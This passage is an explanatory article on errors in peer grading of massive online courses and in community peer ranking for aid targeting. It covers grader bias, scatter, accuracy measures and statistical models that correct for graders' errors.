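# Reliability and errors in peer grading and peer ranking

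## What peer grading and peer ranking are, and what counts as an error

In peer grading, people who submitted work give numerical scores to one another's work. In peer ranking, the members of a group put one another in order, for example from poorest to richest. Teachers of very large courses use peer grading for essays, designs and other work that needs a human reader. Governments and aid agencies use peer ranking for community-based targeting, which means choosing who receives aid by asking the community who is poorest. In both cases the raters are amateurs with a stake in the result, and they make mistakes. An organiser can remove some of these mistakes by combining enough reports, but not all of them.

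### A course and a village

*Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) describes how students graded each other's work in Scott Klemmer's 2012 Coursera course on human-computer interaction. Thousands of students designed a website over five assignments. They first practised grading on sample submissions that staff had already graded. Each student then scored five randomly chosen submissions against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each level of quality, without seeing who had made them. Staff had also graded one of the five, but the student did not know which. Each submission that staff had not graded therefore received about four classmates' grades, and its grade was the median of these. If a student's self-assessment was within five percentage points of the median, the student received the higher of the two.

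*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which Indonesian villagers ranked the households in their neighbourhood to help decide who would get a one-time government payment of about $3. Facilitators held the meetings in December 2008 and January 2009 in more than 400 neighbourhoods, which had 54 households on average. At each meeting, the facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end for the "most well-off" and the other for the "poorest", drew two household name cards from a shuffled stack, and asked, "Which of these two households is better off?" The cards went on the string according to the villagers' answer, and the facilitator then held up a third card, continuing until every household had a place. Meetings took an hour and forty minutes on average. In about half of the neighbourhoods, this order alone determined who got the money.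 In the rest, government enumerators checked the lowest-ranked households first.

Ranking can also be done privately. Before the meetings, the same researchers had asked individual households to rank eight others from poorest to richest, which produces separate lists that someone has to combine. Some courses also use rankings. Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Success*, reviewed 122 studies of peer grading, of which 95 used numerical ratings and 17 used rankings.

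### Why organisers ask peers

The main reason to use peers is cost. A handful of staff cannot read thousands of design projects every week. In Indonesia, ranking meetings cost $65 per village, against $146 for a door-to-door survey of assets from which the government predicted each household's consumption. Counting the villagers' time, the figures are $110 and $153. Evidence from other countries conflicts. *Perceived Need and Measured Well-Being* (Ranucci, Abay and Tiberti, 2025) cites research in which community rankings were cost-effective, but also a study from Bangladesh in which asset surveys and phone-based targeting gave better value. AI is also changing the economics of grading. Coursera's *AI Grading in Peer Reviews* describes a test in which AI graders returned marks within a minute on average, and those marks were 3% lower than the ones classmates gave.

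Organisers also hope that peers know things an outsider cannot see. Alatas and colleagues give the example of a family that falls into poverty because one member is too ill to work. The neighbours know about the illness, but a survey of assets still records the large house. *How much do our neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2025) tested this plausible argument in Central Java by comparing villagers' rankings with several measures of welfare, some more sensitive to recent shocks than others. It found little evidence that the villagers' information captured such shocks better. Cost, and side benefits such as what students learn from reading one another's work, are therefore safer reasons for asking peers.

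### How a report goes wrong

Suppose a classmate gives 68 to an essay that deserves 60. Several different things could explain the extra eight points.

Bias is a grader's steady tendency to score too high (inflation) or too low (deflation). A grader's scores may also vary unpredictably from day to day. Reliability describes how little a grader's scores scatter around the true score once bias is removed, and statisticians measure it as the inverse of the variance of the errors. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) combines bias and reliability in a simple model for massive open online courses (MOOCs). In this model, a grader's score equals the true score, plus the grader's bias, plus a random error whose spread depends on the grader's reliability.

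Some raters don't know enough to answer. At one of the Indonesian meetings, villagers could not place 19 of 67 households, all boarders at a boarding house. This is normal in cities. Dupas, Fafchamps and Houeix (2026), in *Aggregating Partial Rankings from Neighbors*, asked residents of Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire, to rank 14 households in neighbourhoods that often hold more than 200. Most residents did not know many of their neighbours. Raters who don't know a household can leave it out, which yields a partial ranking, or guess, which adds scatter.

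Other raters know the work or the household well but have a different idea of what they should measure. Two careful students may read "creative" in the rubric differently, one as "unusual" and the other as "attractive". If most of the class shares a reading that the teacher did not intend, the students' grades will agree with one another but differ from the teacher's.

All of these are honest errors: the report is wrong, but the rater believed it. A strategic misreport is one the rater knows to be false and submits to gain something or help a friend. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of schemes in which competitors for a prize also judge one another, collects examples from outside the classroom. Employees mark down coworkers who compete with them for a promotion, and entrepreneurs favour friends and family when loans are at stake. A reader cannot tell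 from a single grade, such as a 68, what kind of error produced it.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Three submissions have true scores of 60, 70 and 80. Grader A gives 68, 78 and 88. Grader B gives 50, 75 and 85. A's errors are all +8, so A has a bias of +8 and no scatter. B's errors are −10, +5 and +5. They sum to zero, so B has no bias, but their variance is (100 + 25 + 25)/3 = 50 and their standard deviation is about 7. An organiser who knows A's bias can subtract eight points from each grade to recover the true scores. No fixed correction works for B, whose next error could be positive or negative.

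The usual remedy is to give each submission to several graders and average. Let μ be the average bias of everyone in the class, σ_b² the variance of biases from one grader to another, and σ_e² the variance of the random scatter. If n graders, drawn at random and working independently, score a submission, the error of their average is the mean of their n biases plus the mean of their n random errors. Its expected value is μ and its variance is (σ_b² + σ_e²)/n. A mean squared error is always the square of the expected error plus the variance, so

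$$\text{mean squared error} = \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n}$$

In a class where half the graders behave like A and half like B, the average bias is 4. The biases, 8 and 0, have a variance of 16. The scatter has a variance of 50 for half the class and 0 for the other half, which averages 25. With n graders, the mean squared error is then 16 + 41/n. The typical error, the square root of this, is about 7.5 points with one grader, 5.1 with four and 4.3 with sixteen. Even with a hundred graders it is just above 4, because averaging does not remove the bias common to the whole class. Using the median instead of the mean does not help with this, because if the whole class scores everything four points too high, the median is also four points too high.

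Class-wide inflation is one form of shared error, a mistake that many raters make in the same direction, so that they agree but are wrong. It is the mildest form because it raises every submission's grade equally and leaves the order intact. Errors specific to one submission or household are worse because they can change the order. For example, an attractive page layout may hide a fault from nearly all of a submission's graders, and a whole street may think a family is rich because it lives in a large house. If these errors have variance ω² across submissions, the formula gains another term, ω², which is also not divided by n. Adding raters therefore does not correct the order, but makes it look more certain.

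The Coursera course shows a limit to how much adding graders improves agreement with staff grades. Because every student graded at least one submission that staff had also graded, Kulkarni and colleagues could simulate larger panels. Going from 5 graders to 11 raised the share of submissions within 10% of the staff grade by only 3.6 percentage points, and going from 5 to 101 raised it by 8.1. Even with 101 graders, when independent scatter would have almost disappeared, roughly three submissions in ten were still outside that range.

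### Measuring accuracy

Root mean squared error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error. It is in the same units as the scores, and one large error raises it more than several small errors that add up to the same total. Teachers often find it easier to think about the share of grades within some distance of the true score, usually 10 points. Rank correlation compares two orders without using the scores. It ranges from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for exactly reversed ones. For m items with no ties, Spearman's version equals 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

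A third grader, C, shows why the choice matters. C gives the same three submissions 72, 68 and 80.

| Grader | Scores given | RMSE | Within 5 points | Within 10 points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68, 78, 88 | 8.0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 |
| B | 50, 75, 85 | 7.1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 |
| C | 72, 68, 80 | 7.0 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |

C has the lowest RMSE but is the only one to put the submissions in the wrong order, while A has the highest RMSE and orders them perfectly. The statistical argument for asking for ranks is that they remove the effect of a grader's generosity. Paul and colleagues cite a study in which numerical scores varied considerably while the relative order of submissions stayed stable. But ranks don't show how far apart submissions are. Students in one experiment that Olckers and Walsh quote disliked ranking because it treats two nearly equal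 submissions the same as a pair in which one is very good and the other does not work.

Aid programmes need a different measure, since a household either gets the money or does not. Alatas and colleagues count an exclusion error when a poor household receives nothing and an inclusion error when a household above the poverty line receives the transfer. The targeting error rate is the share of all households that fall into either group. If three of ten households are poor and two of three payments reach poor households, the error rate is two in ten, but the programme has missed one in three poor households and paid only one in seven of the others. The total can therefore hide a high exclusion rate. Across the three selection methods in the Indonesian experiment, the error rate was 32%, but 53% of the poor were excluded. A lottery there would have had an error rate of about 44%, which is a fairer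 benchmark than 100%.

All these measures compare peer reports with a benchmark, such as a staff grade or a household consumption survey, which can contain errors too. In a later run of the Coursera course, several staff members graded the same submissions, and the median gap between one person's grade and the staff average was 6.7%. If a benchmark's errors are random and unrelated to the peers' errors, their variance adds to the measured mean squared error. For example, if the errors in staff grades had a standard deviation of 5 points, flawless peer grades would have an RMSE of 5. Surveys contain errors because people forget what they spent and may understate it if they expect aid to follow. Alatas and colleagues note that their error rates are probably too high for this reason, though the comparison between selection methods is unaffected.

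A benchmark can also understate error. Piech and colleagues defined a submission's true grade as the average score from all the students who graded it, about 160 of them, because they attributed most of the gaps between staff and student grades to ambiguous rubrics. Their model also assumes that students' biases average to zero across the class. Both choices are defensible, but together they hide class-wide inflation by counting it as part of the "true" score.

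### Truth, agreement and opinion

Olckers and Walsh divide the information that peers hold into three kinds, and "error" means something different for each. Ground truth is information that somebody could check. For example, an expert can regrade an essay against the rubric, and a surveyor can measure what a household consumes. Only this kind of information can be audited, meaning that staff or surveyors make a costly check of some reports. Common information is what all the raters would agree on if they saw it clearly, but the organiser cannot verify it. For example, neighbours may all recognise who most needs help in a place where nobody has a usable measure of need. Each rater may know only part of this information. One neighbour may know that the first family is poorer than the second, another that the second is poorer than the third, and either may misjudge what they see.

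Subjective information is opinion, such as which people are interesting to follow on social media. Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, and a rater accused of lying can always reply that the report was sincere.

Poverty does not fit neatly into any one of these classes. Indonesian villagers ranked widowed households as poorer than typical households with the same consumption. This is an error if the standard is a consumption survey. But if poverty also includes a household's future ability to earn a living, the villagers may have been right, and the survey data can't show whether they were.

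## How peer graders err: inflation, deflation and inconsistency

Ground truth is easier to approximate for student work than for poverty, so peer graders' errors are easier to measure. Much of the evidence comes from the first two runs of the Coursera human-computer interaction course, in spring and autumn 2012. Piech and colleagues count 7,240 students across the two runs, who handed in 13,972 submissions and gave 63,199 grades. Most submissions received only four or five peer grades, but the few that staff had also graded received about 160 each, which makes it possible to study the graders themselves.

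### Distance from the staff grade

For each staff-graded submission, Kulkarni and colleagues compared the staff grade with the median of five randomly drawn student grades, repeating the draw 1,000 times. In the first run of the course, 34.0% of the medians were within 5% of the staff grade and 56.9% were within 10%. In the second run, 42.9% were within 5% and 65.5% were within 10%. These margins are percentages of the maximum mark, so 5% on a typical 35-point assignment is 1.75 points.

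Piech and colleagues write that 43% of submissions received a grade more than 10 points away from the staff grade. That figure describes the first run of this course, where 56.9% were within 10% of the staff grade and the other 43.1% were not. Kulkarni and colleagues report a similar figure, 42.9%, but it measures agreement: the share of grades in the second run that were within 5% of the staff grade.

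Piech and colleagues chose the average student grade as their benchmark and compared it with the median of four grades. The grades look much better against this benchmark.

| Share of median peer grades | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of the staff grade | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| Within 10% of the staff grade | 56.9% | 65.5% |
| Within 5 points of the average student grade | 51% | 59% |
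| Within 10 points of the average student grade | 81% | 88% |

Both comparisons use the same course and nearly the same number of graders, yet the share within 10 points differs by more than 20 percentage points. The gap arises because the students' average grade often differed from the staff member's grade. In another version of their paper, Piech and colleagues give their impression that the students' average was the more consistently accurate of the two. Some individual results were very bad by either benchmark, and the worst simulated median in the first run was 43 points below the students' own average.

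Errors on single assignments partly cancel over a whole course. Kulkarni and colleagues estimate that more than 75% of students ended with a course grade within 5% of what staff would have given, and that grading errors changed the pass or fail result of fewer than 45 students in each run, about 6%. These estimates assume that errors in a student's grades on different assignments are unrelated. That is reasonable for errors caused by harsh or generous graders, because the course chose graders at random each week, but less reasonable when a student's written English or taste in design puts off most graders every week.

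### Who inflates and who deflates

The class as a whole did not inflate grades much compared with staff. In the first run, the peer median was below the staff grade in 48.2% of the simulated cases and above it in 40.2%. In the second run, it was below in 36.0% and above in 46.4%. Adding a constant to every grade did not significantly improve accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues also report an average difference of 3% between peer and staff grades, but high and low errors must offset each other in that average, since more than half of the grades were off by more than 5%.

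Individual students differed in how generously they graded. Piech and colleagues compared each grade with their statistical model's estimate of the submission's true score, so "generous" here means generous by the standards of the class. Students who did better on the assignment graded less generously, almost without exception across the range of grades. Students were least biased when they graded work of about the same standard as their own. The best students marked the worst submissions down significantly, and the worst students inflated the best ones. A plausible explanation is that students judge others' work against their own, so someone who has just struggled to produce a poor prototype sees an excellent one as further above the norm than it is.

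Graders on average also pulled grades towards the middle, raising those of weak submissions and lowering those of strong ones. This and the previous pattern can both hold, even though they seem opposed, because the very best and very worst students are a small part of any panel. Some of the pull comes from the limits of the scale, since a grader can overmark a submission worth 95 out of 100 by only five points but can undermark it by far more. An honest grader who is unsure how good a submission is will also tend to stay near the middle. The organiser loses information at both ends of the scale, because random errors are more likely to put submissions in the wrong order when their grades are closer together.

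Reluctance to hurt classmates only pushes grades up. *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (Paul, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 papers on the subject, along with 414 Reddit posts and comments. In one of those papers, a survey by Seneviratne and colleagues, 38% of student graders were reluctant to give low marks and 22% had difficulty keeping personal feelings out of their grading. A student who gives 60 to work worth 50 out of such reluctance knows the grade is too high, so the error is not quite honest, although nobody gains much from it.

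Students are most generous when grading themselves. In the Coursera course, they rated their own work 7% higher than staff did on average. The median submission's self-grade was 6% above the median peer grade in the first run and 7.5% above it in the second. Students had some reason to aim high, because a self-grade within five points of the peer median could raise their final mark, and Kulkarni and colleagues think some students tried to game this rule. But a self-grade more than five points above the median gained them nothing, and more students overshot that margin in the second run than in the first.

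Nationality made a smaller difference. Graders scored work from their own country 3.6% higher than work from elsewhere, even though they could not see who had made it. Leaving out students from the United States, the largest group, reduced the difference to about 2%. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that graders may understand designs for their own surroundings better, that they may have guessed the maker's country and voted for it, that cultures value different things in a design, or that students in different countries read the rubric differently. Only the second explanation is favouritism. The effect on final grades was probably slight. Roughly three students in ten lived in the United States, so each grader of an American's submission had about that chance of being American, which would add about one point on average. A student from a country with few participants would almost never have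 received this increase.

### Inconsistent graders

After bias is removed, the remaining scatter in peer grades varies with the submission, the grader and the time spent grading. Piech and colleagues found that the very best and worst submissions were the easiest to grade, and those one standard deviation below the mean were the hardest. Students with better grades were generally more reliable graders, but the top students were less accurate than those who did very well but were not at the top. The evidence for this exception is weak (p = 0.04 in an analysis with many comparisons), and they don't explain it.

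The pattern was clearer for time spent grading. The quickest students graded inconsistently and slightly inflated grades, perhaps because they skimmed submissions and gave them decent marks. Students who took a long time were also less consistent than those in between. On most assignments the scatter was smallest at around 20 minutes, and the difference from the slow graders was about 0.3 standard deviations. Piech and colleagues suggest that a long session may mean that the grader had trouble understanding the work. If so, making everyone grade for 20 minutes would not produce the same consistency, since some graders now finish in that time because they find the submission clear.

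Kulkarni and colleagues found that three-quarters of assessments on the median assignment took less than 13.1 minutes, which makes the 20 minutes harder to interpret. Either the 20 minutes covers more than one submission, or most of the class graded faster than the most consistent graders.

The scatter in individual grades is clearest in another course, which Luo, Robinson and Park studied in *Peer Grading in a MOOC*. Maps and the Geospatial Revolution was a five-week Pennsylvania State University course that ran on Coursera in 2013. For the final assignment, students designed a map that told a story, and classmates scored it from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria, for a maximum of 12. Unlike the students in the design course, these graders had no practice session. Luo and colleagues analysed the 1,825 maps that had five grades each.

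They calculated an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in single scores that comes from real differences between the maps. It was 0.26. The other three-quarters or so came from the graders, through differences in generosity as well as scatter. (Luo and colleagues call this figure reliability, but it describes agreement among all the graders of a set of works, not the steadiness of any one of them.) Averaging raises it. If a single grade has an intraclass correlation of ρ, the average of k grades has

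$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.262, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of five graders a reliability of 0.64, the same figure Luo and colleagues report. They recommend three to five graders as a rule of thumb. Reaching 0.8 would take twelve, and most students would not put up with grading that many submissions. Agreement was lowest on the quality of the cartography, the criterion that depended most on what the course had taught.

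A few grades were far less accurate than the rest. Luo had the instructor's grades for a random 93 of the maps, and on most of these the individual student scores were within three points of the instructor's. On two maps, four students and the instructor agreed to within two points, while the fifth student was at least eight points away. Carelessness, random marking or a wish to harm a rival could each explain such a grade.

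### Whether an error repeats

An organiser can correct a grader's bias only if it lasts. Piech and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between a student's estimated bias on one assignment and on the next, so bias on one assignment accounts for about a tenth of the variation in bias on the next (0.33² ≈ 0.11). The correlation between students' own grades on successive assignments was 0.46. Graders' reliability, meaning how consistently they graded, had only a low correlation from one assignment to the next.

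Both correlations probably understate how stable graders are, because each estimate rests on about five grades. Even if every true score were known, a grader's average error over five submissions would estimate the bias with a standard error of σ/√5, or about 0.45σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the grader's random errors. The variance of those errors is much harder to estimate. With five normally distributed errors, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(2/4), or 71%, of the true variance. A grader whose reliability never changed could therefore look careful one week and careless the next by chance. The low correlation for reliability does not prove that carefulness changes from week to week, but five grades a week are too few to tell careful students from careless ones, which limits what the statistical corrections can do.

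Feedback can also reduce bias. Kulkarni and colleagues randomly divided 756 students who had finished the second assignment of the second run into two groups. One group saw a note above the grading sheet saying whether their last grading had been "too high", "too low" or "just right", based on how their grade for a single submission compared with the staff grade, with a 10% margin. The other group saw a blank space. Afterwards, the median grade from the first group was 6.77% away from the staff grade and that from the second group 7.74%, so the note removed about an eighth of the error. The gain was modest, but the feedback was crude. One submission is not enough to distinguish a generous student from one who made a one-off mistake, so some students must have received advice they did not need.

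Practice may also have helped. Over the five assignments, the share of peer medians within 10% of the staff grade was 49.1%, 53.6%, 60.9%, 68.5% and 64.3%. The rise also appeared among students who finished the course, so weaker students leaving does not fully explain it. But the assignments were different tasks, and staff had graded only a handful of submissions for each.

Between the two runs, the teachers rewrote the rubrics. They had noticed that students agreed more on questions whose quality levels used the same sentence structure, and that words such as "trivial" and "interesting", which made sense to students on campus, confused people online. They also split questions that asked for two judgements at once. The typical error fell from 12.4% to 9.9%. Some of this improvement may have come from a change in who set the staff grades. In the second run, they included volunteers chosen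 from the best students of the first, and former students may well judge work more as current students do.

### How closely teachers agree with peers, and with one another

Most research on peer grading reports a correlation between peer and teacher marks. In the Coursera design course it was 0.73. In the map course, the median of five peer grades correlated with the instructor's grade at 0.62 and the mean at 0.66. Students' grades of their own maps correlated with it at only 0.34. Luo and colleagues attribute the mean's higher correlation to the small number of extreme scores. The median is less affected by such scores, but it uses less of the information in the grades.

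The instructor's grades in the map course include two zeros that distort these figures. Two of the 93 maps had disappeared from the web by the time the instructor graded them, some months after the course. All five classmates had given them high scores. The zeros almost certainly lower the correlations, and they exaggerate inflation. The mean peer grade was 9.10 out of 12 and the instructor's mean was 8.68, a gap of 0.42 points. Without the two zeros, the instructor's mean rises to 8.87, which cuts the gap roughly in half.

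The results of these two courses are typical. *Peer assessment in the digital age* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) pooled studies published since 1999 and found an average correlation of 0.63 between peer and teacher ratings. An earlier meta-analysis by Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000), cited by Luo and colleagues, found 0.69 in older studies. It also found closer agreement when students gave a single overall mark based on clear criteria.

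Li and colleagues found higher agreement, measured by correlation, in graduate courses than in undergraduate or school ones, and for individual work than for group work. Correlations were also higher when raters wrote comments as well as giving scores, and when students helped set the criteria. Large online courses meet some of the favourable conditions, such as matching graders to submissions at random, but they usually fail others, since correlations were also higher when grading was on paper, voluntary and not anonymous. By contrast, several of the studies in Paul, Shah and colleagues' review recommend anonymity as a way to get more honest grades. These are comparisons between studies, not experiments, so other differences between classes may explain the results. For example, classes whose teachers let students sign their grades may also be smaller and friendlier.

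A correlation of 0.63 or 0.69 between peer and teacher grades doesn't show how generous the peer graders are, since it would not change if every student added 15 points to every grade they gave. It also depends on the errors in the teacher's grades. If the marks of two equally good teachers correlate at 0.7 and their errors are independent, even flawless peer grades would correlate with either teacher's marks at only √0.7, or about 0.84. In that case, 0.63 is better than it looks when compared with 1.

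The only direct evidence on staff grading in the Coursera design course comes from its third run, in which three staff members graded each of 50 submissions. All three grades were within 5% of the submission's final grade for 28% of submissions and within 10% for 42%. Much of the disagreement came from interpretation. For example, one assignment asked for storyboards that showed what users need without tying them to a particular design, and staff differed over how much a storyboard could imply about the design.

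Students disagreed with each other far more than staff did. In the second run, all of a submission's peer grades fell within 5% of each other in only 4.0% of cases and within 10% in 16.9%. Students disagreed by 25.0% on average, and staff by 6.7%. The 5% and 10% figures are a little unfair to students, because four or five peer grades are less likely to fall in a narrow band than three staff grades, but the difference in average disagreement is too large for this to explain. One classmate is a much worse judge than one staff member, and a panel of classmates closes much of that gap. According to Paul and colleagues' 2025 review, Zarkoob and colleagues found that more than four peer graders, combined with a statistical model, had a smaller average error than teaching assistants.

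### What newer studies add

The same review suggests that grading errors in the two Coursera courses were fairly mild. Formanek and colleagues found agreement of 0.32 between graders in an online astronomy course, close to the 0.26 in the map course. But Jimenez-Romero and colleagues measured an average error of 42% against teachers' scores, and Han and colleagues found that when nobody regulated the grading, students sometimes gave scores as much as 50 points higher than teaching assistants did. The design course had practice grading, detailed rubrics and hidden staff-graded submissions, so its low inflation may not occur in courses without these safeguards. The grading scale may also matter, since Nakayama and colleagues got better results from a 5-point scale than from a 10-point one.

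Students have noticed the inconsistency. In the 2026 review, Paul and colleagues found that doubts about accuracy and reliability were the most common complaint, appearing in 46.7% of the papers and 57.7% of the Reddit items. One student had received 90, 17 and 72 out of 90 for the same assignment. People with a grievance are more likely to post, so the Reddit share doesn't reliably show how most students feel. In the map course's final survey, 62% of those who answered the question agreed that their grades had been fair, and fewer than 10% disagreed.

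The newest complaint comes from some students on Reddit, who believe that classmates paste essays into ChatGPT and pass on the mark it produces. One described two graders who both gave 6 out of 10, with a comment that began "The author". This is only suspicion so far, and nobody in the review counted how often it happens. If it is common, it would make the measures in this section misleading, because two graders who rely on the same chatbot would agree closely and raise the intraclass correlation without giving the organiser a second independent opinion. They would also share any mistakes the chatbot makes.

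## Estimating and correcting each grader's errors

Part of a student's grading bias carries over from one assignment to the next, so an organiser can estimate and subtract it. Piech and colleagues did this for the Coursera design course using only the grades students gave one another. They modelled how a grade arises, then used the grades to estimate the scores, biases and reliabilities most likely to have produced them.

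### How a grade arises in the model

In symbols, the basic model's sum of true score, bias and random error is:

$$y_{ij} = s_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

The organiser sees only y, the grade that grader j gives to submission i. The random errors e are normally distributed around zero, with a variance that can differ between graders.

Each unknown also has a prior, a probability distribution over the values considered plausible before seeing the grades. True scores follow a normal distribution around a class average. Biases follow a normal distribution around zero, so individual students may grade generously or harshly, but the average student is expected to do neither. Reliabilities follow a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values.

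The priors keep a handful of grades from producing extreme estimates. Suppose a student's five grades average 8 points above the true scores, the student's random errors have a standard deviation of 5, and biases across the class have a standard deviation of 6. The estimate weights the grades and the prior by their precision, the inverse of variance. The five grades have a precision of 5/25 = 0.2 and the prior has 1/36 ≈ 0.028, so the estimated bias is 8 × 0.2/0.228, or about 7. If the student's random errors had a standard deviation of 10, the estimate would be only about 5, because chance could explain more of the gap.

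### Finding scores and biases together

That calculation assumed the true scores were known, but in practice they are not. An organiser could find them by subtracting each grader's bias from their grades and averaging the results, but the biases are also unknown at the start, and finding them by comparing the grades with the true scores requires knowing those scores.

Expectation-maximisation can estimate scores and biases together by starting from a rough guess and improving it in rounds. The first guess for each submission's score might be the average of its grades. If a student gave 92 to a submission whose average was 84, that 8-point gap, together with the gaps on the other submissions the student graded, gives a first estimate of the student's bias. Subtracting the estimated biases from the grades gives new scores, which are used to re-estimate the biases, and the rounds continue until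 the estimates stop changing much.

Piech and colleagues obtained their main results with Gibbs sampling, which uses random draws instead of single best guesses. It starts from arbitrary values and draws each unknown in turn from the distribution implied by the current values of all the others. After many rounds, the draws cover the plausible values in proportion to their probability, and their spread shows how uncertain each score is. Piech and colleagues ran 800 rounds, discarded the first 80 and averaged the rest. On the first run of the course, Gibbs sampling took about five minutes and expectation-maximisation took seven seconds, with almost identical typical errors of 5.42 and 5.43 points.

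Both methods depend on graders overlapping. If only one student graded a submission, a high grade could mean good work or a generous grader. When several students grade the same submission and each also grades other submissions, their disagreements show which graders are more generous than others.

### One submission worked by hand

Suppose a submission has received grades of 92, 90, 84 and 70, and the organiser has already estimated the graders' biases and scatter. The prior is given by the class average of 75 and the true scores' standard deviation of 10.

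| Source | Grade | Bias | Corrected grade | Standard deviation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 92 | +8 | 84 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Second grader | 90 | +8 | 82 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Third grader | 84 | 0 | 84 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Fourth grader | 70 | −2 | 72 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Prior | | | 75 | 10 | 0.01 |

The estimate is the average of the corrected grades and the prior mean, weighted by precision:

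$$\hat{s} = \frac{0.04(84 + 82 + 84) + 0.01(72) + 0.01(75)}{0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01} = \frac{11.47}{0.14} \approx 81.9$$

The raw median is 87, five points above the corrected grade, because two generous students graded the same submission. Most of the difference comes from subtracting the biases, which alone lowers the unweighted average from 84 to 80.5. Giving less weight to the erratic fourth grader raises it to 82.5, and the prior then lowers it slightly.

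The standard deviation of the estimate is √(1/0.14), or about 2.7 points. This is slightly too low because it treats the biases as known exactly. If each bias were uncertain by 3 points, the standard deviation would be about 3.1.

### Two ways to use more information

Five grades give little information about a grader, so Piech and colleagues tried two ways of adding more. In the first, a student's bias on one assignment follows a normal distribution around their bias on the previous one. If a student graded generously last week, the estimate of their bias this week starts out generous, and the new grades can revise it. The grades must first be put on a common scale, because biases varied more on some assignments than on others.

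The second variant sets a grader's reliability to θ₀ + θ₁s, where s is the true score of the grader's own work and θ₀ and θ₁ are the same for everyone. It therefore estimates only two reliability parameters for the whole class, whereas the basic model estimates a separate reliability for each student. However, it treats two students with equal true scores as equally reliable graders, even if one is careful and the other careless.

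Students' grades were correlated from one assignment to the next, so using past marks would have improved accuracy, but Piech and colleagues left them out to give each student a clean slate. They did link a grader's reliability to the grader's own mark, because this affects only how much that person's grades count. The link also means that a student's grading can slightly affect the student's own mark, which they suggest might encourage more careful grading.

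### How much accuracy improved

To test the models, they drew four student grades at random for each staff-graded submission, estimated its score, and compared the estimate with their benchmark, the average student grade. They repeated this 3,000 times per submission. They chose their models using the first run of the course and kept the second run for the test.

| Method | RMSE, first run | RMSE, second run | Within 10 points, first run | Within 10 points, second run |
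|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of four grades | 7.95 | 6.43 | 81% | 88% |
| Bias only | 5.42 | 4.84 | 92% | 96% |
| Bias and reliability | 5.40 | 4.81 | 94% | 96% |
| Bias carried over between assignments | 5.40 | 4.75 | 94% | 97% |
| Reliability tied to the grader's own grade | 5.30 | 4.73 | 95% | 97% |

The best model cut the typical error by a third in the first run and by slightly more than a quarter in the second. (Piech and colleagues give the second figure as 31%, but a fall from 6.43 to 4.73 is 26%.) The bias-only model achieved about 95% of the gain. This figure probably overstates the importance of bias, because that model also replaces the median with a weighted average and uses the prior on true scores. If errors are normally distributed, the average of four grades has a typical error about 8% smaller than their median, even without bias correction.

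The results also call for caution because staff had graded only three to five submissions per assignment. The figures for each run are therefore based on at most about 25 pieces of work, however many times the simulation drew from them. The test also used the students' own consensus as its benchmark, which is easier to match than a teacher's grade.

Estimating each student's reliability added almost nothing. To find out why, Piech and colleagues generated artificial grades from their own model, so its assumptions were certain to hold. Even with the right model, the reliabilities were hard to estimate from four grades per submission, and using them made a notable difference only when students graded more than ten submissions each. A fifth grade per submission would have helped more, lowering the typical error to 4.19 points in the first run and 4.36 in the second.

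The models also show which submissions need more grading. After all the grading, the probability that the estimate was within 10 points of the true score was still below 90% for 54% of submissions. That share is probably too high, because the probabilities were too low. Estimates given a 90 to 95% probability were within 10 points more than 95% of the time. For 15% of submissions, two grades were enough to reach 90%, usually because the work was near the class average and both graders agreed. An organiser could have assigned their remaining graders to other submissions.

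### Why general inflation stays hidden

A peer-only model estimates each student's generosity relative to other students, and it cannot measure the generosity of the whole class. Add a constant c to every true score and subtract it from every bias. Each grade is then

$$(s_i + c) + (b_j - c) + e_{ij} = s_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

which is what it was before. Every value of c fits the grades equally well, and collecting more of them does not help.

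In the worked example, suppose the whole class is five points more generous than the staff. Measured against the staff's standard, the four biases are then +13, +13, +5 and +3, and the class average is 70. The same calculation now gives 76.9, five points below the earlier 81.9. The students' grades fit both answers equally well, and the model gives 81.9 only because its prior sets the average bias at zero.

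Later models have the same limit. Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki (2024), in *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades*, fix the average bias at zero and use a separate difficulty term for each assignment to account for the class average. They applied the model to a biology course in the United States in which students graded four assignments on a scale of 1 to 7. The estimated difficulty rose with each assignment, by about 1.35 points in total. But the estimates would have been the same if students had become stricter graders during the course.

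Staff can estimate the average error in peer grades by grading a sample of submissions themselves. If the peer grades on that sample average six points above the staff's, the organiser can subtract six points from every student's grade. The correction becomes more precise as staff grade more submissions, while extra peer grades for each submission add little. If the gap between the peer consensus and the staff grade has a standard deviation of 7 points across submissions, five staff-graded submissions estimate the average gap with a standard error of about 3 points, and twenty reduce it to about 1.6.

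### A course where a plain average did as well

These models did not succeed in every course. Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2016), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, tested them on a compulsory computer science course at the University of Hamburg, where 219 active students worked in groups of up to three on 19 exercises. Each submission usually received about six peer grades, three self-grades and a grade from one of six teaching assistants. A student gave about 57 grades over the semester, far more than most students in the Coursera course.

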